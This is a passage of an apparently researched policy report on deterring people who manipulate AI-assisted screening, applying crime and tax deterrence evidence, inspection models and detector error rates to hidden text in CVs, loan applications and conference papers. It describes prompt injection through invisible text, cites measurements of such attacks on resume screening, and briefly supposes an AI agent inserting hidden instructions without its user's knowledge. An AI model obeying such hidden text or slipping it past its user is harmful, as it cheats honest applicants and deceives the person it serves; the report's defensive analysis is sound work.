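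| Administrative costs | Favour liability, because courts act only after harm | Favour penalties only if detection is cheap |

Liability and penalties for false statements rely on different knowledge because they have different aims. A factory owner often knows the cheapest way to make a machine safe, and liability leaves the owner free to choose it. The institution wants manipulators to stop entirely, so they have no sensible level of care to find. But they do know whether their claims are true. A penalty for false statements uses that knowledge by giving liars a reason to hold back, without requiring the institution to verify every honest person's claims.

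Hardening also has an advantage over regulation because it doesn't depend on compliance. Regulators have to inspect factories and punish violations because owners can ignore safety rules, whereas a program that strips out hidden text works without the cooperation of the person who hid it. But manipulators, unlike accidents, adapt to safeguards. If an institution blocks white text, they may try visible instructions or false claims instead. An institution that estimates the benefit of hardening from past attempts may therefore overestimate it.

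Shavell's comparison fits the institution more closely than the manipulator. A lender whose system is easy to fool can harm honest borrowers, much as a careless factory owner can harm workers. A government could require the lender to harden its system, or let the borrowers sue. Lawsuits would do little if rejected borrowers never found out that they were denied a loan because of someone else's manipulation.

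In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), neither liability nor regulation is always better, and using them together is generally an advantage.

### What each approach costs

An institution pays for hardening whether or not anyone attacks, but it pays for hearings and sanctions only when it catches somebody. A threat that deters nearly everyone is therefore cheap to carry out. Shavell (2012) finds a similar advantage in negligence law, under which courts examine how careful people were only if harm occurs, whereas regulators have to check whether people are following the rules even when nothing has gone wrong.

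The saving is smaller for manipulation because the harm is often invisible. People notice when a wall collapses, but an honest applicant who loses a job to a cheat sees only an ordinary rejection. The institution therefore has to inspect for manipulation, and it pays for those inspections even if everyone is honest.

Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications, and 200 of the applicants would exaggerate their income if there were no penalty. Verifying an income costs $20, or $200,000 for all of them. The lender could instead verify a random half for $100,000 and punish the liars it finds, at a cost of $5,000 per case. If the threat deters all but four of the 200, the lender will catch two on average and spend $110,000 in total. If the threat deters nobody, the lender will catch about 100 and spend $600,000. It could save money by dropping most of the cases, but future applicants would then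 have less reason to believe the threat.

Penalties therefore cost more the less they deter manipulation, while the cost of hardening is more predictable. The comparison is much simpler for invisible text. If cleaning a file costs ten cents, the lender can clean all 10,000 files for $1,000, less than the cost of a single case.

These figures leave out the time that honest applicants spend finding payslips and answering questions. Stigler criticises enforcement agencies for not fully counting the burden they place on other people. An employer or lender may make the same mistake, because its applicants bear that burden.

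The number of cases is also a poor measure of how well penalties work. Stigler cites America's Federal Trade Commission, which inspected 12,625 plants in 1966 to check the labels on furs and textiles, and settled 213 cases. He objects that such figures cannot show how much enforcement is worthwhile. A small number of cases may mean that the threat deters nearly everyone, or that inspectors miss nearly all violations. Random inspections are more informative because they let an institution estimate how much manipulation remains.

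A penalty that benefits one institution may also harm others, because penalties can displace manipulation just as hardening can. Becker argues that offenders can switch between victims, so when one person's efforts make conviction more likely, offences against that person probably fall by much more than offences overall. If a lender receives fewer false applications after introducing a penalty, some of the applicants who would have lied to it may be lying to its competitors instead.

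### When harm is catastrophic or irreversible

The deterrence condition contains no term for harm to other people. Manipulators weigh their own gains and losses, so the penalty needed to outweigh a gain of $100,000 is the same whether the manipulation would cost others $1,000 or $1 billion. The size of the harm still matters because no threat deters everybody. Some people misjudge the odds, some expect to remain anonymous, and others have nothing to lose.

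Suppose that an average of one person a year tries to manipulate a system despite the penalty, with a 30% chance of success. Hardening that reduces that chance to 10% prevents an average of 0.2 successes a year. If each success does harm worth *H*, the hardening saves an average of 0.2 × *H* a year. If it costs $200,000 a year, it is worthwhile once *H* exceeds $1 million. One false loan application will rarely do that much damage, but a manipulated ranking of safety reports at a chemical plant could do far more, which would justify paying for the hardening even in years when nobody attacked.

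Becker accepts that fines are not enough when the harm exceeds the offender's resources, and he would add prison or other punishments. These may deter more people, but they would not compensate the victims of such an accident. Shavell's point about ability to pay therefore favours prevention most strongly when the possible harm is enormous.

Whether the harm can be undone also matters. A lender that discovers a false application may be able to recover the loan, and a conference can retract a paper. Reversing the decision reduces both the harm, *H*, and the manipulator's gain, *b*. But a hospital cannot take back a transplanted organ after discovering that somebody manipulated the waiting list.

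Averages are less useful when a single successful manipulation could cause a disaster. A large lender can absorb a few bad loans and learn from them, but the operator of a chemical plant cannot wait for an explosion to learn how to set penalties. The operator should harden the system before there is any record of attempts. If it cannot make successful manipulation unlikely enough, it should keep the AI system out of the decision.

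## Does the certainty of punishment deter more than its severity?

A risk-neutral manipulator should react the same way to a doubled chance of punishment as to a doubled punishment. Real offenders seem to react much more to the chance of punishment than to its severity, and above all to the chance of getting caught. The evidence comes mostly from research on crime and tax, and only some of it applies to people who manipulate AI systems.

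### Police numbers and prison sentences

Nagin (2013) reported in the review *Deterrence* that studies consistently find that police presence deters crime, whether a city hires more officers or deploys its existing ones differently. He also reported that lengthening already long prison sentences has at most a modest effect. Chalfin and McCrary (2017), in *Criminal Deterrence*, found considerable evidence that crime responds to police and to attractive legal jobs, but far less evidence that it responds to the severity of sanctions. Doob and Webster (2003) went further in *Sentence Severity and Crime*, agreeing that the justice system as a whole deters crime but arguing that researchers should accept that harsher sentences do not deter more of it.

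Economists express the effect of police numbers on crime as an elasticity. An elasticity of −0.5 means that 10% more police reduces crime by about 5%. It is hard to estimate because cities often hire police when crime is rising, which can make the extra officers look ineffective. According to Chalfin (2016), studies designed to avoid this problem consistently find that police reduce crime, with elasticities from about −0.1 to −1. The most precise estimates, cited by Anker, Doleac and Landersø in *The effects of DNA databases on the deterrence and detection of offenders*, are −0.67 for murder, −0.56 for robbery and −0.23 for burglary.

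Some of the best evidence comes from changes in policing that were made for reasons unrelated to crime levels. After September 11, 2001, the American government introduced a colour-coded terrorism alert system. When the alert level rose, police presence around the Mall in Washington reportedly increased by half, and crime there fell.

### Getting caught

In a later chapter, also called *Deterrence*, Nagin makes the usual claim about certainty more precise. Almost all the evidence concerns the certainty of arrest, not the later steps of prosecution, conviction and sentence. Nagin therefore concludes that the certainty of apprehension is what deters, and that research has not shown that laws making prison compulsory after conviction do the same.

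An institution can similarly distinguish detection and attribution, which together correspond to apprehension, from enforcement. In the simple model, it gains as much from a 10% improvement in enforcement as from a 10% improvement in detection. The crime research supports spending on detection and attribution, but provides little evidence about the value of punishing a larger share of the people already caught.

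Getting caught can hurt an offender even before any formal punishment, through the loss of friends, a job or a reputation. Suppose a lawyer caught hiding an instruction in a filing would face a $5,000 fine and lose $45,000 worth of business once clients heard about it. Doubling the fine would raise the total cost of getting caught by only 10%, from $50,000 to $55,000, while doubling the chance of getting caught would double the expected cost. Nagin offers such informal losses as one explanation for the greater effect of certainty. The explanation applies much less to a job applicant whom nobody knows, or whose application the employer quietly discards.

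Police also deter people without arresting anyone. Nagin calls officers in this role sentinels and thinks this is the main way policing deters crime. In a randomised experiment in Minneapolis, police roughly doubled their patrols at some of the places with the most crime, and calls about crime fell by 6% to 13% compared with similar places. Arrest rates don't capture this effect because they leave out crimes that people decided not to commit.

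*Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), the US National Institute of Justice's summary of Nagin's work, calls the certainty of getting caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". But Nagin himself writes that certainty deters only if it leads to something unpleasant, although the consequence need not be extreme.

### What longer sentences add

Nagin considers five studies of the threat of prison convincing, and their results differ widely.

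| Threat | People studied | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A short jail term for not paying a fine | People who owed court-ordered fines | Substantially more people paid |
| At least 25 years in prison for a third "strike" | Californians with two convictions for serious or violent crimes | About 20% fewer arrests |
| Longer federal sentences for gun crimes | People in Richmond, Virginia, particularly those with felony records | None apparent |
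| Adult courts instead of juvenile courts | Young people in Florida turning 18 | Too small to distinguish from zero |
| Adult courts instead of juvenile courts | Young men in a national survey | No convincing change in the crimes they reported committing |

The California result comes from *Does Three Strikes Deter?* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2007), which compared two groups of people after they had served their sentences. Comparing crime before and after the law would have mixed deterrence with the effect of locking people up. One group had two strike convictions. The other had one and had stood trial for a second strike, but the court convicted them of a lesser offence. Trial outcomes depend partly on luck, and the groups were similar in age, race and time spent in prison. The main difference was that only the first group would face the third-strike penalty if convicted again.

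A 20% reduction in arrests is clear evidence that severity can deter, but it is small compared with the threatened increase in punishment that produced it. If the third strike tripled the sentence these people would otherwise have faced, the elasticity would be about −0.1. Helland and Tabarrok also estimated that imprisoning someone for 25 years or more probably costs far more than the crimes it prevents would have.

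A study of an Italian clemency found a much larger effect. Italy released prisoners early, but anyone who reoffended could have to serve the rest of the old sentence as well as a new one. Each 10% increase in the suspended sentence was associated with 7.4% fewer convictions. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, points out that people with longer suspended sentences had also spent less time in Italy's overcrowded prisons, so they may have committed fewer crimes because prison had harmed them less. It is harder to separate these two explanations in the Italian study than in the California one, which relies on chance differences in trial outcomes.

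Nagin interprets the five studies as evidence of diminishing returns. The threat of a few days in jail can change behaviour when there was no real threat before, but adding five years to a 20-year sentence changes little. If bans work in the same way, a conference that doesn't punish authors for hiding instructions could gain a lot by introducing a one-year ban. A conference that extended a ten-year ban to 15 years would probably gain much less, because few people planning a submission will think hard about a penalty that far in the future.

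Trading severity for certainty can also reduce the total punishment imposed. Durlauf and Nagin compare the two while holding the expected sentence, *p* × *L*, constant, where *p* is the chance of punishment and *L* is its length. A 10% chance of a ten-year ban and a 50% chance of a two-year ban both average one year of ban per attempt. If people respond more to *p*, the second policy leads to fewer attempts and so fewer total years of bans. Becker made the opposite case, for rare but enormous fines. The reduction in bans has to justify the extra resources used for detection, which are very small for hidden text.

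### Detection and Denmark's DNA database

A DNA database makes the people in it easier to catch without changing their sentences, so it offers an unusually direct test of whether a higher chance of detection deters crime. Until May 2005, Danish police registered the DNA only of people suspected of the most serious crimes, and only when a particular investigation needed it. A reform that month extended registration to anyone charged with an offence with a maximum sentence of at least 18 months. The share of charged men who entered the database rose from 4% in May to almost 40% in October.

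Anker and colleagues studied 38,674 men aged 18 to 30, comparing those charged in the two years before the reform with those charged in the two years after it and allowing for existing trends. They left out the summer of 2005, when staff holidays delayed the change. Whether a man entered the database depended heavily on when police happened to charge him, and the men charged before and after the reform had similar predicted risks of reoffending.

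Registration reduced the chance of a conviction for a new crime within a year by 6.5 percentage points, a 42% reduction from the pre-reform rate of 15.3%. Over three years the reduction was 4.7 points from a rate of 37.5%, and statistically weaker. Some men who escaped registration at first were added to the database after a later charge, which may have hidden part of the long-term effect.

These figures understate deterrence because a database also helps police solve the crimes people still commit, which raises the number of convictions. To separate the two effects, Anker and colleagues used the fact that the laboratory can take four weeks to process a sample. When police charged somebody within three weeks of a crime, as they did in about 80% of the cases they solved, a database match was very unlikely to have helped. A fall in these fast charges therefore reflects a change in behaviour,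 while slower charges reflect both the change in behaviour and the improvement in detection.

They estimated that registration raised the chance that police would identify an offender by 3 to 4 percentage points, and that a 1% increase in the probability of detection reduced crime by 2.7% over three years. This elasticity of −2.7 is larger than the elasticities for police numbers, probably because hiring 1% more officers raises the chance of detection by less than 1%.

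DNA registration had the largest proportional effect on first-time offenders, cutting their chance of a new conviction within a year by 71%, compared with 30% for men with earlier charges. An institution could copy the method by telling anyone it catches manipulating a submission that it will inspect all their later ones. But the Danish men knew that police had their DNA, which they couldn't easily change, whereas someone caught manipulating a submission may be able to start again with a new email address.

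### What Danish taxpayers reported

Like a false claim in a job or loan application, tax evasion involves a written statement to an institution that may not check it, so it is a closer comparison than burglary. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. They thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the rest. The next year, they sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

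The audits found far more evasion on income that people had to declare themselves than on income that employers, banks and other third parties reported directly to the tax authority. The working-paper version of *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* gives an evasion rate of 37% for self-reported income and 0.3% for income that third parties reported. Because third parties reported 95% of all income, these rates imply that Danes evaded tax on about 2% of income overall.

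*Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, a summary by America's National Bureau of Economic Research, attributes the low overall rate of tax evasion more to third-party reporting than to moral reluctance to cheat. When the tax authority already knows somebody's salary, a lie about it will almost certainly fail and expose the liar. But people who run their own businesses may also differ from employees in their willingness to cheat, so third-party reporting may not explain the whole gap between 0.3% and 37%.

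The audit letters are a cleaner test of certainty because the researchers assigned them at random and did not change the penalties. The letters raised self-reported income, and those that stated a higher probability of an audit raised it more. Kleven and colleagues also found that people who had been audited reported substantially more income the following year, probably because they now thought detection was more likely.

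For a lender, the most useful result is the contrast between the two kinds of income. It suggests that taking salaries from payroll records, instead of asking applicants to type them in, could reduce false claims far more than a harsher warning about lying. Payroll records harden the decision against false salaries and also deter lying, because the lender can use them to identify applicants who lie. Many claims in a CV, such as having led a successful project, have no equivalent record and will remain self-reported.

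### What people think the risk is

People can't respond to a risk they don't know about. An author submitting to a conference usually doesn't know what share of hidden instructions the organisers catch, and has to guess from rumours, news and personal experience. Tyler (2025) reviews research on perceived risk and concludes that people's estimates often, but not always, affect whether they break rules. The likelihood of punishment matters most, followed by its speed and then its severity.

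Harsher sentences may deter so little partly because people don't notice them. People can see a police officer on the street, but somebody planning a crime is unlikely to notice that a legislature has raised the maximum sentence from eight years to ten. Even people who notice a change may not commit fewer crimes. In one of the studies of young people reaching adulthood, men on average thought that their chance of jail for stealing a car had risen by 5.2 percentage points, but there was no convincing evidence that they committed fewer crimes.

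If a conference quietly raises its detection rate from 10% to 50%, it will catch five times as many hidden instructions but deter almost nobody at first. The authors it punishes will learn about the change, and their friends may too, but everyone else needs to hear about it from the conference. The Danish letters show that this can be cheap, since a letter costs much less than an audit.

Readers can't work out the risk of being caught from a count of punished authors, so the conference could instead plant hidden instructions in test papers and publish the share that its scanner finds. The figure has to be accurate. If it is too high, authors who hide instructions and aren't caught will learn that the risk is lower than the conference says, and others may learn this from them, particularly if someone posts a successful trick online.

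Publicity may also teach people the trick, since thousands of readers can learn about white text from a news story about a punished job applicant. The institution can reduce this problem by publicising the punishment and the detection rate but not the applicant's wording.

### Swift and certain sanctions

The speed of punishment has received much less attention than its certainty or severity. One reason, according to Nagin, is that it is hard to measure. Another is that its theoretical effect is unclear. Anyone would rather pay a fine later than sooner, but a person facing some other punishment may want to get it over with.

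The best-known attempt to deter people through faster punishment is Hawaii's Opportunity Probation with Enforcement, or HOPE, which the judge Steven Alm started in 2004. People on probation stay out of prison as long as they follow rules such as taking drug tests. In Hawaii, probation officers had often tolerated many violations before asking a judge to imprison someone, sometimes for years. Under HOPE, a judge warned everyone at the start that each violation would lead to jail. Drug tests were frequent and random, and anyone who failed one went to jail almost immediately, usually for a few days. The programme made punishment faster and more certain but much less severe.

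Angela Hawken and Mark Kleiman evaluated the HOPE programme in a randomised trial with about 500 people, reported in *Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions* (2009). Within a year, police had arrested 21% of those in HOPE for a new crime, compared with 47% of those on ordinary probation. People in HOPE failed 13% of their drug tests, compared with 46% for the other group.

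A larger trial did not reproduce this success. Pamela Lattimore and colleagues, in *Outcome Findings from the HOPE Demonstration Field Experiment* (2016), randomly assigned more than 1,500 people in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas to a version of HOPE or to ordinary probation. Arrests did not fall significantly, apart from drug-related arrests at one site. The difference between the trials may have come from the people involved, from Alm's personal influence, or from ordinary probation that was already stricter than Hawaii's, which would have left HOPE less certainty to add. The four-site trial is the better guide to how the programme works when copied elsewhere, so an institution should not expect much from speed alone.

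Acting quickly still has practical benefits. If a conference takes 18 months to investigate an author, the author can submit to several more conferences in the meantime, and witnesses may forget how a document was prepared. A quick decision also reaches other authors while they still remember the case. But an institution that punishes people within days has less time to hear their explanations, which matters if some of them did nothing wrong.

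### How much of this applies to AI manipulation?

The evidence on certainty probably applies best to calculating, professional manipulators. A consultant who writes dozens of bids a year, or a marketing agency that plants text on clients' websites, has good reason to find out how often institutions catch people, and also has a reputation to lose. Such professionals may respond more strongly to the risk of being caught than the young men in the DNA study, many of whom probably acted on impulse. They may also respond more to severity than ordinary offenders do, because they are more likely to read the rules and work out how a larger penalty would affect them.

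Much of the crime research concerns visible police, who have no direct counterpart when someone manipulates an AI-assisted decision. In September 1944, German soldiers occupying Denmark arrested the country's entire police force. According to an account Nagin cites, street crimes such as robbery then rose sharply, but fraud was less affected. A person typing white text into an application at home is more like a fraudster than a robber. The nearest equivalent of a patrol might be a notice on the upload page, shown before applicants submit, that software will scan their files for hidden text. The Danish tax letters suggest that such a notice could work, but the police studies can't show how well.

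A more serious difficulty is that elasticities describe changes from the detection rate that researchers studied, and can give absurd answers at much lower rates. If the DNA study's figure of −2.7 applied at every level, raising the chance of detection from 1% to 2% would cut attempts by about 85%. But for the building firm that expects $29,500 from hiding an instruction in its bid and would lose $50,000 if punished, the same change only raises the expected sanction from $500 to $1,000, which gives it no reason to change its mind.

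An institution can avoid this problem for hidden text by scanning every file. Detection rates for exaggerated achievements and flattering language will probably stay low, and small improvements in detection may deter very few people.

Automating the attempts changes the calculation again. Suppose somebody uses an AI agent to send 1,000 manipulated applications, and an employer has a 1% chance of catching each one. If the employer can link all the applications to their sender, it will almost certainly catch the sender, but if each application carries a different false name, the sender loses only about ten and keeps the other 990. The certainty of punishment therefore has to be measured for the person behind the software, because an employer may block many applications without anyone facing a penalty.

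An agent might also add a hidden instruction without its user's knowledge. The threat of punishment can't discourage a decision that the user didn't make, but it could give users a reason to check what their software sends, if the institution tells them in advance that they are responsible for it.

An employer could measure some of these effects by adapting the Danish letters. It could warn a random half of its applicants that it scans for hidden text, scan every file, and compare the number of hidden instructions in each half. This would measure deterrence better than police usually can, because the scanner would find most white text whether or not the applicant had been warned. The main obstacle is getting enough applicants. If 2% of people normally hide an instruction and 2,000 apply, the unwarned half will contain about 20 cases. Even if the warning halved manipulation, the warned half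 would contain about 10, and the difference could be due to chance.

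## How much should an institution inspect when honest people can be wrongly accused?

An employer that scans every file for hidden text still has to decide how many visible claims to check and what to do about the people its checks flag. More inspection is not always better, because although it discourages lying, it costs money and sometimes gets an honest person into trouble.

### Scores that people can fake

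Strategic classification is the study of scoring rules when the people being scored respond to them. Researchers usually treat it as a game in which the institution first announces how it will score people, and they then decide whether to change their features. Some changes are real improvements, such as earning a qualification, and others are fake.

Suppose a lender scores applicants on their income, a professional credential and the savings they say they have. Savings predict well whether honest applicants will repay, but anyone can type in a larger number. If the lender can only change the scoring rule, it has to give reported savings less weight or ignore them. Applicants then gain little or nothing by lying about their savings, but an honest applicant with a low income and large savings may not get the loan.

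Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026) add inspection to this game in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*. A lender can ask for bank statements, and if the risk of a check stops people from lying about their savings, the lender can use savings in its score again. They find that inspection is most valuable for features that are informative, easy to fake and capped at a maximum value. If job applicants rate their own skills out of ten, the best will say ten and everyone else can copy them, because the employer cannot set the bar any higher. Without an upper limit, the employer could sometimes set the bar so high that only people who started near it would find it worthwhile to fake the difference.

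### Inspection as a price

In this model, inspection adds to the price of faking each feature. An applicant who falls short of the bar can give up, improve honestly or fake something. Faking a feature costs *c* in effort, and the lender detects the fake with probability *p*. The stakes, Δ, are the difference between how well off the applicant is with the loan and how well off they are if the lender catches them. They include the lost loan as well as any penalty. Faking therefore costs *c* + *p* × Δ on average, and the lender deters it when

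*p* × Δ ≥ *D*

where *D* is the gain from faking, meaning the cost of the cheapest honest improvement minus *c*. If no honest improvement is worth its cost, *D* is the value of the loan minus *c*.

In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's example, a loan is worth 1 to the applicant and getting caught is worth −1, so Δ is 2. Earning the credential costs 0.6. Before any inspection, faking income costs 0.3 and faking savings costs 0.2. They compare detection rates of 5% and 40%, and the same formula gives the row for 20%.

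| Chance of detection | Cost of faking income | Cost of faking savings | Cost of earning the credential | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Fake savings |
| 20% | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Fake savings or earn the credential |
| 40% | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Earn the credential |

A 40% detection rate is twice what the lender needs. A 20% rate cancels the 0.4 gain from faking savings, and 15% is enough for income. The lender has to reach both rates, because an applicant who faces checks only on savings will fake income instead. If the lender's only penalty is refusing the loan, Δ falls to 1 and the rate needed for savings doubles to 40%.

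The lender also needs a 40% inspection rate, even with the full penalty, if the applicant has no affordable way to improve. The applicant's alternative to faking savings is then to give up, so faking gains 0.8 instead of 0.4. Inspection still prevents the lie, but the applicant gets neither a loan nor a credential.

### When more inspection makes decisions worse

Inspections also flag honest people. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti study a simpler case in which some applicants are qualified and the rest can only get in by faking. Suppose half are qualified, faking costs 0.2, the stakes are 2, and the chance of wrongly flagging an honest applicant is a tenth of the chance of catching a faker. Their formula for accuracy then gives these results:

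| Chance of catching a faker | Do unqualified people fake? | Honest applicants wrongly flagged | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Yes | 0% | 50% |
| 20% | Yes | 2% | 59% |
| 39% | Yes | 3.9% | 68% |
| 40% | No | 4% | 98% |
| 70% | No | 7% | 96.5% |
| 100% | No | 10% | 95% |

Accuracy peaks when the rate is just high enough to deter faking. Above 40%, the lender has nobody left to deter, so extra inspection only produces more false accusations. A very harsh penalty may stop honest people from applying too. If the stakes were 20 instead of 2, they would stay away once the detection rate passed 50%.

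Inspecting slightly too little reduces accuracy far more than inspecting too much. A lender that aims for a 40% inspection rate and reaches only 39% loses 30 percentage points of accuracy, while one that overshoots to 50% loses half a point. Since no lender will know the exact gain from faking, it should aim somewhat above its best estimate of the right rate, at least when the sanction for a false flag is mild.

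The sudden jump at 40% happens because every unqualified applicant in the example is identical. Real applicants differ in how much they would lose if caught. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that the best single inspection rate usually deters the people with the most to lose but leaves some faking by others, because catching the last few isn't worth the extra inspection. A lender that still finds some false claims may therefore already be inspecting the right amount.

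### Harsher penalties or more inspection?

Applicants in the model respond only to *p* × Δ, so the lender faces the same trade-off between certainty and severity as in Becker's model. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that a self-interested firm chooses the harshest penalty allowed and as little inspection as possible, because inspection costs money and loses it some good applicants.

A social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who counts everybody's welfare, also counts the harm to people who are falsely accused. If that harm grows with the square of the stakes, the planner's best choice is

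Δ = √(2(*qα* + *k*) / (*hqα*))

Here *q* is the share of applicants who are qualified, *α* is the chance of a false flag relative to the chance of catching a faker, *k* is the cost of inspection, and *h* is the weight given to the harm. The formula does not include *D*, the gain from faking. When faking becomes more profitable, the planner should inspect more and keep the penalty the same.

One of Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's illustrations uses *q* = 0.5, *α* = 0.16, *k* = 0.12 and *h* = 0.22, which would put the planner's stakes at about 4.8. Suppose the law allows stakes of up to 8 and the gain from faking is 0.8. The firm would choose stakes of 8 and a detection rate of 10%, while the planner would choose 4.8 and 17%. The planner's policy wrongly flags more honest people, 2.7% of them compared with 1.6%, but each suffers much less, so the total harm is about 40% lower.

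This result depends on the harm growing faster than the penalty. If doubling the penalty only doubled the harm, the planner would also choose the harshest penalty. This assumption seems reasonable for careers, since a researcher can recover from a one-year ban but may never recover from a permanent one. The assumption is less convincing for small fines.

Employers probably resemble the firm more than the planner. An employer that rejects an honest applicant who was wrongly flagged loses one candidate among many, and the applicant may never learn why. A right of appeal would make such mistakes more visible and more damaging to the employer, although Ebrahimi and Franceschetti do not model appeals.

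### Whom to inspect on a limited budget

An institution that can't inspect everyone has to choose whom to inspect. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) study applicants who each claim one of several levels of need or merit, with larger payments for higher levels. The institution announces how often it will inspect each level. To be cautious, Das and colleagues assume that applicants settle on whichever stable pattern of claims is worst for the institution, where "stable" means nobody could do better by changing only their own claim.

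Suppose 1,000 people apply to a charity for grants. Based on need, 650 are entitled to $1,000, 330 to $2,000 and 20 to $3,000. Anyone caught exaggerating must repay the grant and pay another $1,500. Somebody entitled to $1,000 can gain $1,000 by claiming $2,000, at the risk of paying $3,500, so the charity has to inspect 29% of the $2,000 claims to deter this. The same person could gain $2,000 by claiming $3,000, at the risk of paying $4,500, so the charity has to inspect 44% of those claims. It can ignore the $1,000 claims because nobody gains by claiming too little. If everyone is honest, the charity makes about 103 inspections.

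But 103 inspections are enough only while most people are honest. If all 1,000 applicants claimed $3,000, the charity could inspect only about one in ten, so lying would be profitable. Each liar is safer because the others are lying. Das and colleagues calculate a minimum budget below which no inspection rule can exclude this outcome. It equals the number of applicants multiplied by the gap between the two largest payments, divided by the penalty for a false claim to the largest. For the charity, that is 222 inspections. With slightly more than that, the charity would need a complicated rule that changed with the claims it received. A simple promise to inspect 44% of the $3,000 claims, however many arrive, requires capacity for 444 inspections.

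An institution therefore needs much more inspection capacity than it expects to use. A charity could arrange for temporary staff in case of a surge in large claims, and say so publicly.

If an institution checks several features, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti recommend increasing inspection where a small increase would deter the most valuable group of fakers. This may not be where the largest lies are possible, and high claims are not always the best ones to inspect. When different applicants can fake different combinations of features and the number of inspections is capped, finding the best allocation is computationally very hard, so the institution will have to use a sensible approximation.

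The two papers seem to disagree about how severe penalties should be. Das and colleagues prove that a higher penalty, with inspection adjusted to match, never leaves the institution or society worse off. But their model assumes that inspections never mistake an honest person for a liar, so no innocent person is penalized. An institution should rely on their result only for checks that are almost never wrong, such as comparing a claimed degree with the university's own records.

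### What the models leave out

Both models assume that applicants know the inspection rate and the penalty, correctly judge which choice benefits them most, and have no moral objection to lying. Real applicants often have to guess the rate, and many would not lie even if they stood to gain from it. The calculated rates are therefore the ones needed to deter a well-informed, cool-headed cheat.

The models also assume that the institution knows whom to punish. If the applicant in the loan example could reapply under a new name after each failure, each attempt to fake savings would cost only 0.2. At a 20% detection rate, the applicant would need 1.25 attempts on average, for a total cost of 0.25, much less than the 0.6 cost of the credential. The lender would have to detect 67% of the fakes, instead of 20%, to make honesty cheaper.

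In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's main model, the chance of detection depends on which feature an applicant fakes but not on the size of the lie. But large exaggerations are often easier to notice. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that when this is the case, applicants may prefer to spread small exaggerations over several features. A lender that checks one claim in depth would mostly miss these.

### Why a flagged person may well be innocent

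Scanning for hidden text costs so little that an institution can inspect everybody. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 CVs from the recruitment company hireEZ with a scanner that could process them all for about $20. The scanner flagged about 1% of them for hidden text that appeared intended to influence automated screening. In more than 90% of the flagged CVs, the hidden text contained material such as lists of skills but no instructions.

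Suppose a conference receives 20,000 submissions, of which 200 (1%) contain manipulation. Its detector catches 90% of the manipulated submissions and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones, so it flags 180 manipulated submissions and 198 honest ones. Although the detector is right about 99% of honest submissions, more than half of the submissions it flags are honest, because honest submissions are so much more common.

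In general, the chance that a flagged submission is guilty is

*πd* / (*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

where *π* is the share of submissions that are manipulated, *d* is the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* is the share of honest submissions that it wrongly flags. For the same detector, the answer changes a great deal with *π*:

| Share manipulated | Guilty flagged | Innocent flagged | Chance that a flagged submission is guilty |
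|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,800 | 180 | 91% |
| 1% | 180 | 198 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 18 | 200 | 8% |

Successful deterrence therefore makes each accusation less reliable. If the threat of a ban cut manipulation from 1% to 0.1%, and a committee kept punishing people based only on the detector's result, more than nine in ten of the people it punished would be innocent.

Some real detectors are far worse than this. Zhang and colleagues tested three general-purpose detectors of prompt injection on 10,000 CVs, of which 100 were manipulated. One caught 87 of the 100 but flagged more than 9,000 honest CVs. The other two flagged about a dozen each, and roughly half of those were honest. These tools look for suspicious wording, but most of the hidden text was ordinary professional terms. The hireEZ scanner did much better because it looked for text that people could not see. Even so, about 14% of the CVs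 it flagged were probably honest. Common causes of these false alarms included decorative text in the background colour, fragments of watermarks left by file-conversion software, and oddly formatted headers and footers.

Even when a detector's error rate is very low, all of its flags can be wrong. The detector in *PhantomLint* flagged three of the 3,257 papers accepted by ICML, a large machine-learning conference, in 2025. All three flags were errors, which gives an error rate of 0.092%. Two occurred because text-recognition software misread words containing non-English characters, a kind of mistake that could affect some authors more than others.

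### What should come before a sanction

How sure an institution needs to be depends on how much worse it is to punish an innocent person than to let a guilty one go. If it is *r* times as bad, the institution should punish only when the chance of guilt is above *r* / (*r* + 1). That is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad, 91% if punishing the innocent is ten times as bad, and 99% if it is 99 times as bad. In the conference example, a flag gives a 48% chance of guilt, which is below even the 50% standard. Rejecting a paper might justify a standard near 91%, but a ban that could end a career needs one closer to 99%.

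A second check can make it much more likely that a flagged submission is guilty. If the conference runs another detector with the same error rates on the 378 flagged submissions, and the two detectors make mistakes independently, both will flag 162 guilty submissions and two innocent ones. The chance of guilt rises to 99%, but another 18 guilty submissions are cleared. If the same watermark confuses both detectors, their mistakes are not independent, and their agreement adds very little evidence of guilt.

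Zhang and colleagues' second method gave an AI model images of each page along with the extracted text, and asked it what a reader would not see. Manual checks of 100 CVs flagged by both methods found manipulation in every one. Among CVs flagged by only one method, the share with manipulation was 60% for the original scanner and 48% for the image comparison, which sometimes reported that plainly visible text was hidden. Even with no errors in 100 cases, the true error rate could be up to about 3%, so agreement between detectors should not replace a person's judgement.

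The conference should therefore have somebody open the original file, find the flagged passage and confirm that an ordinary reader would miss it. At ten minutes each, checking all 378 flagged submissions would take 63 hours. The submitter should then see the evidence and have a chance to explain it, and someone other than the accuser should decide. Meanwhile, the conference can delete the hidden text and review the paper as usual.

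### Proving who hid the text, and why

Inspecting a file can prove that it contains hidden text, and anyone with a copy can repeat the test, but it rarely proves who put the text there. A CV may have passed through a recruiter, a paid writer and a downloaded template, and a paper may have eight authors, only one of whom worked on the final version. Zhang and colleagues' reviewers judged intent from the words and how they were concealed, without explanations from the applicants. That was reasonable for estimating how common manipulation is, but an institution that plans to punish somebody needs that person's explanation.

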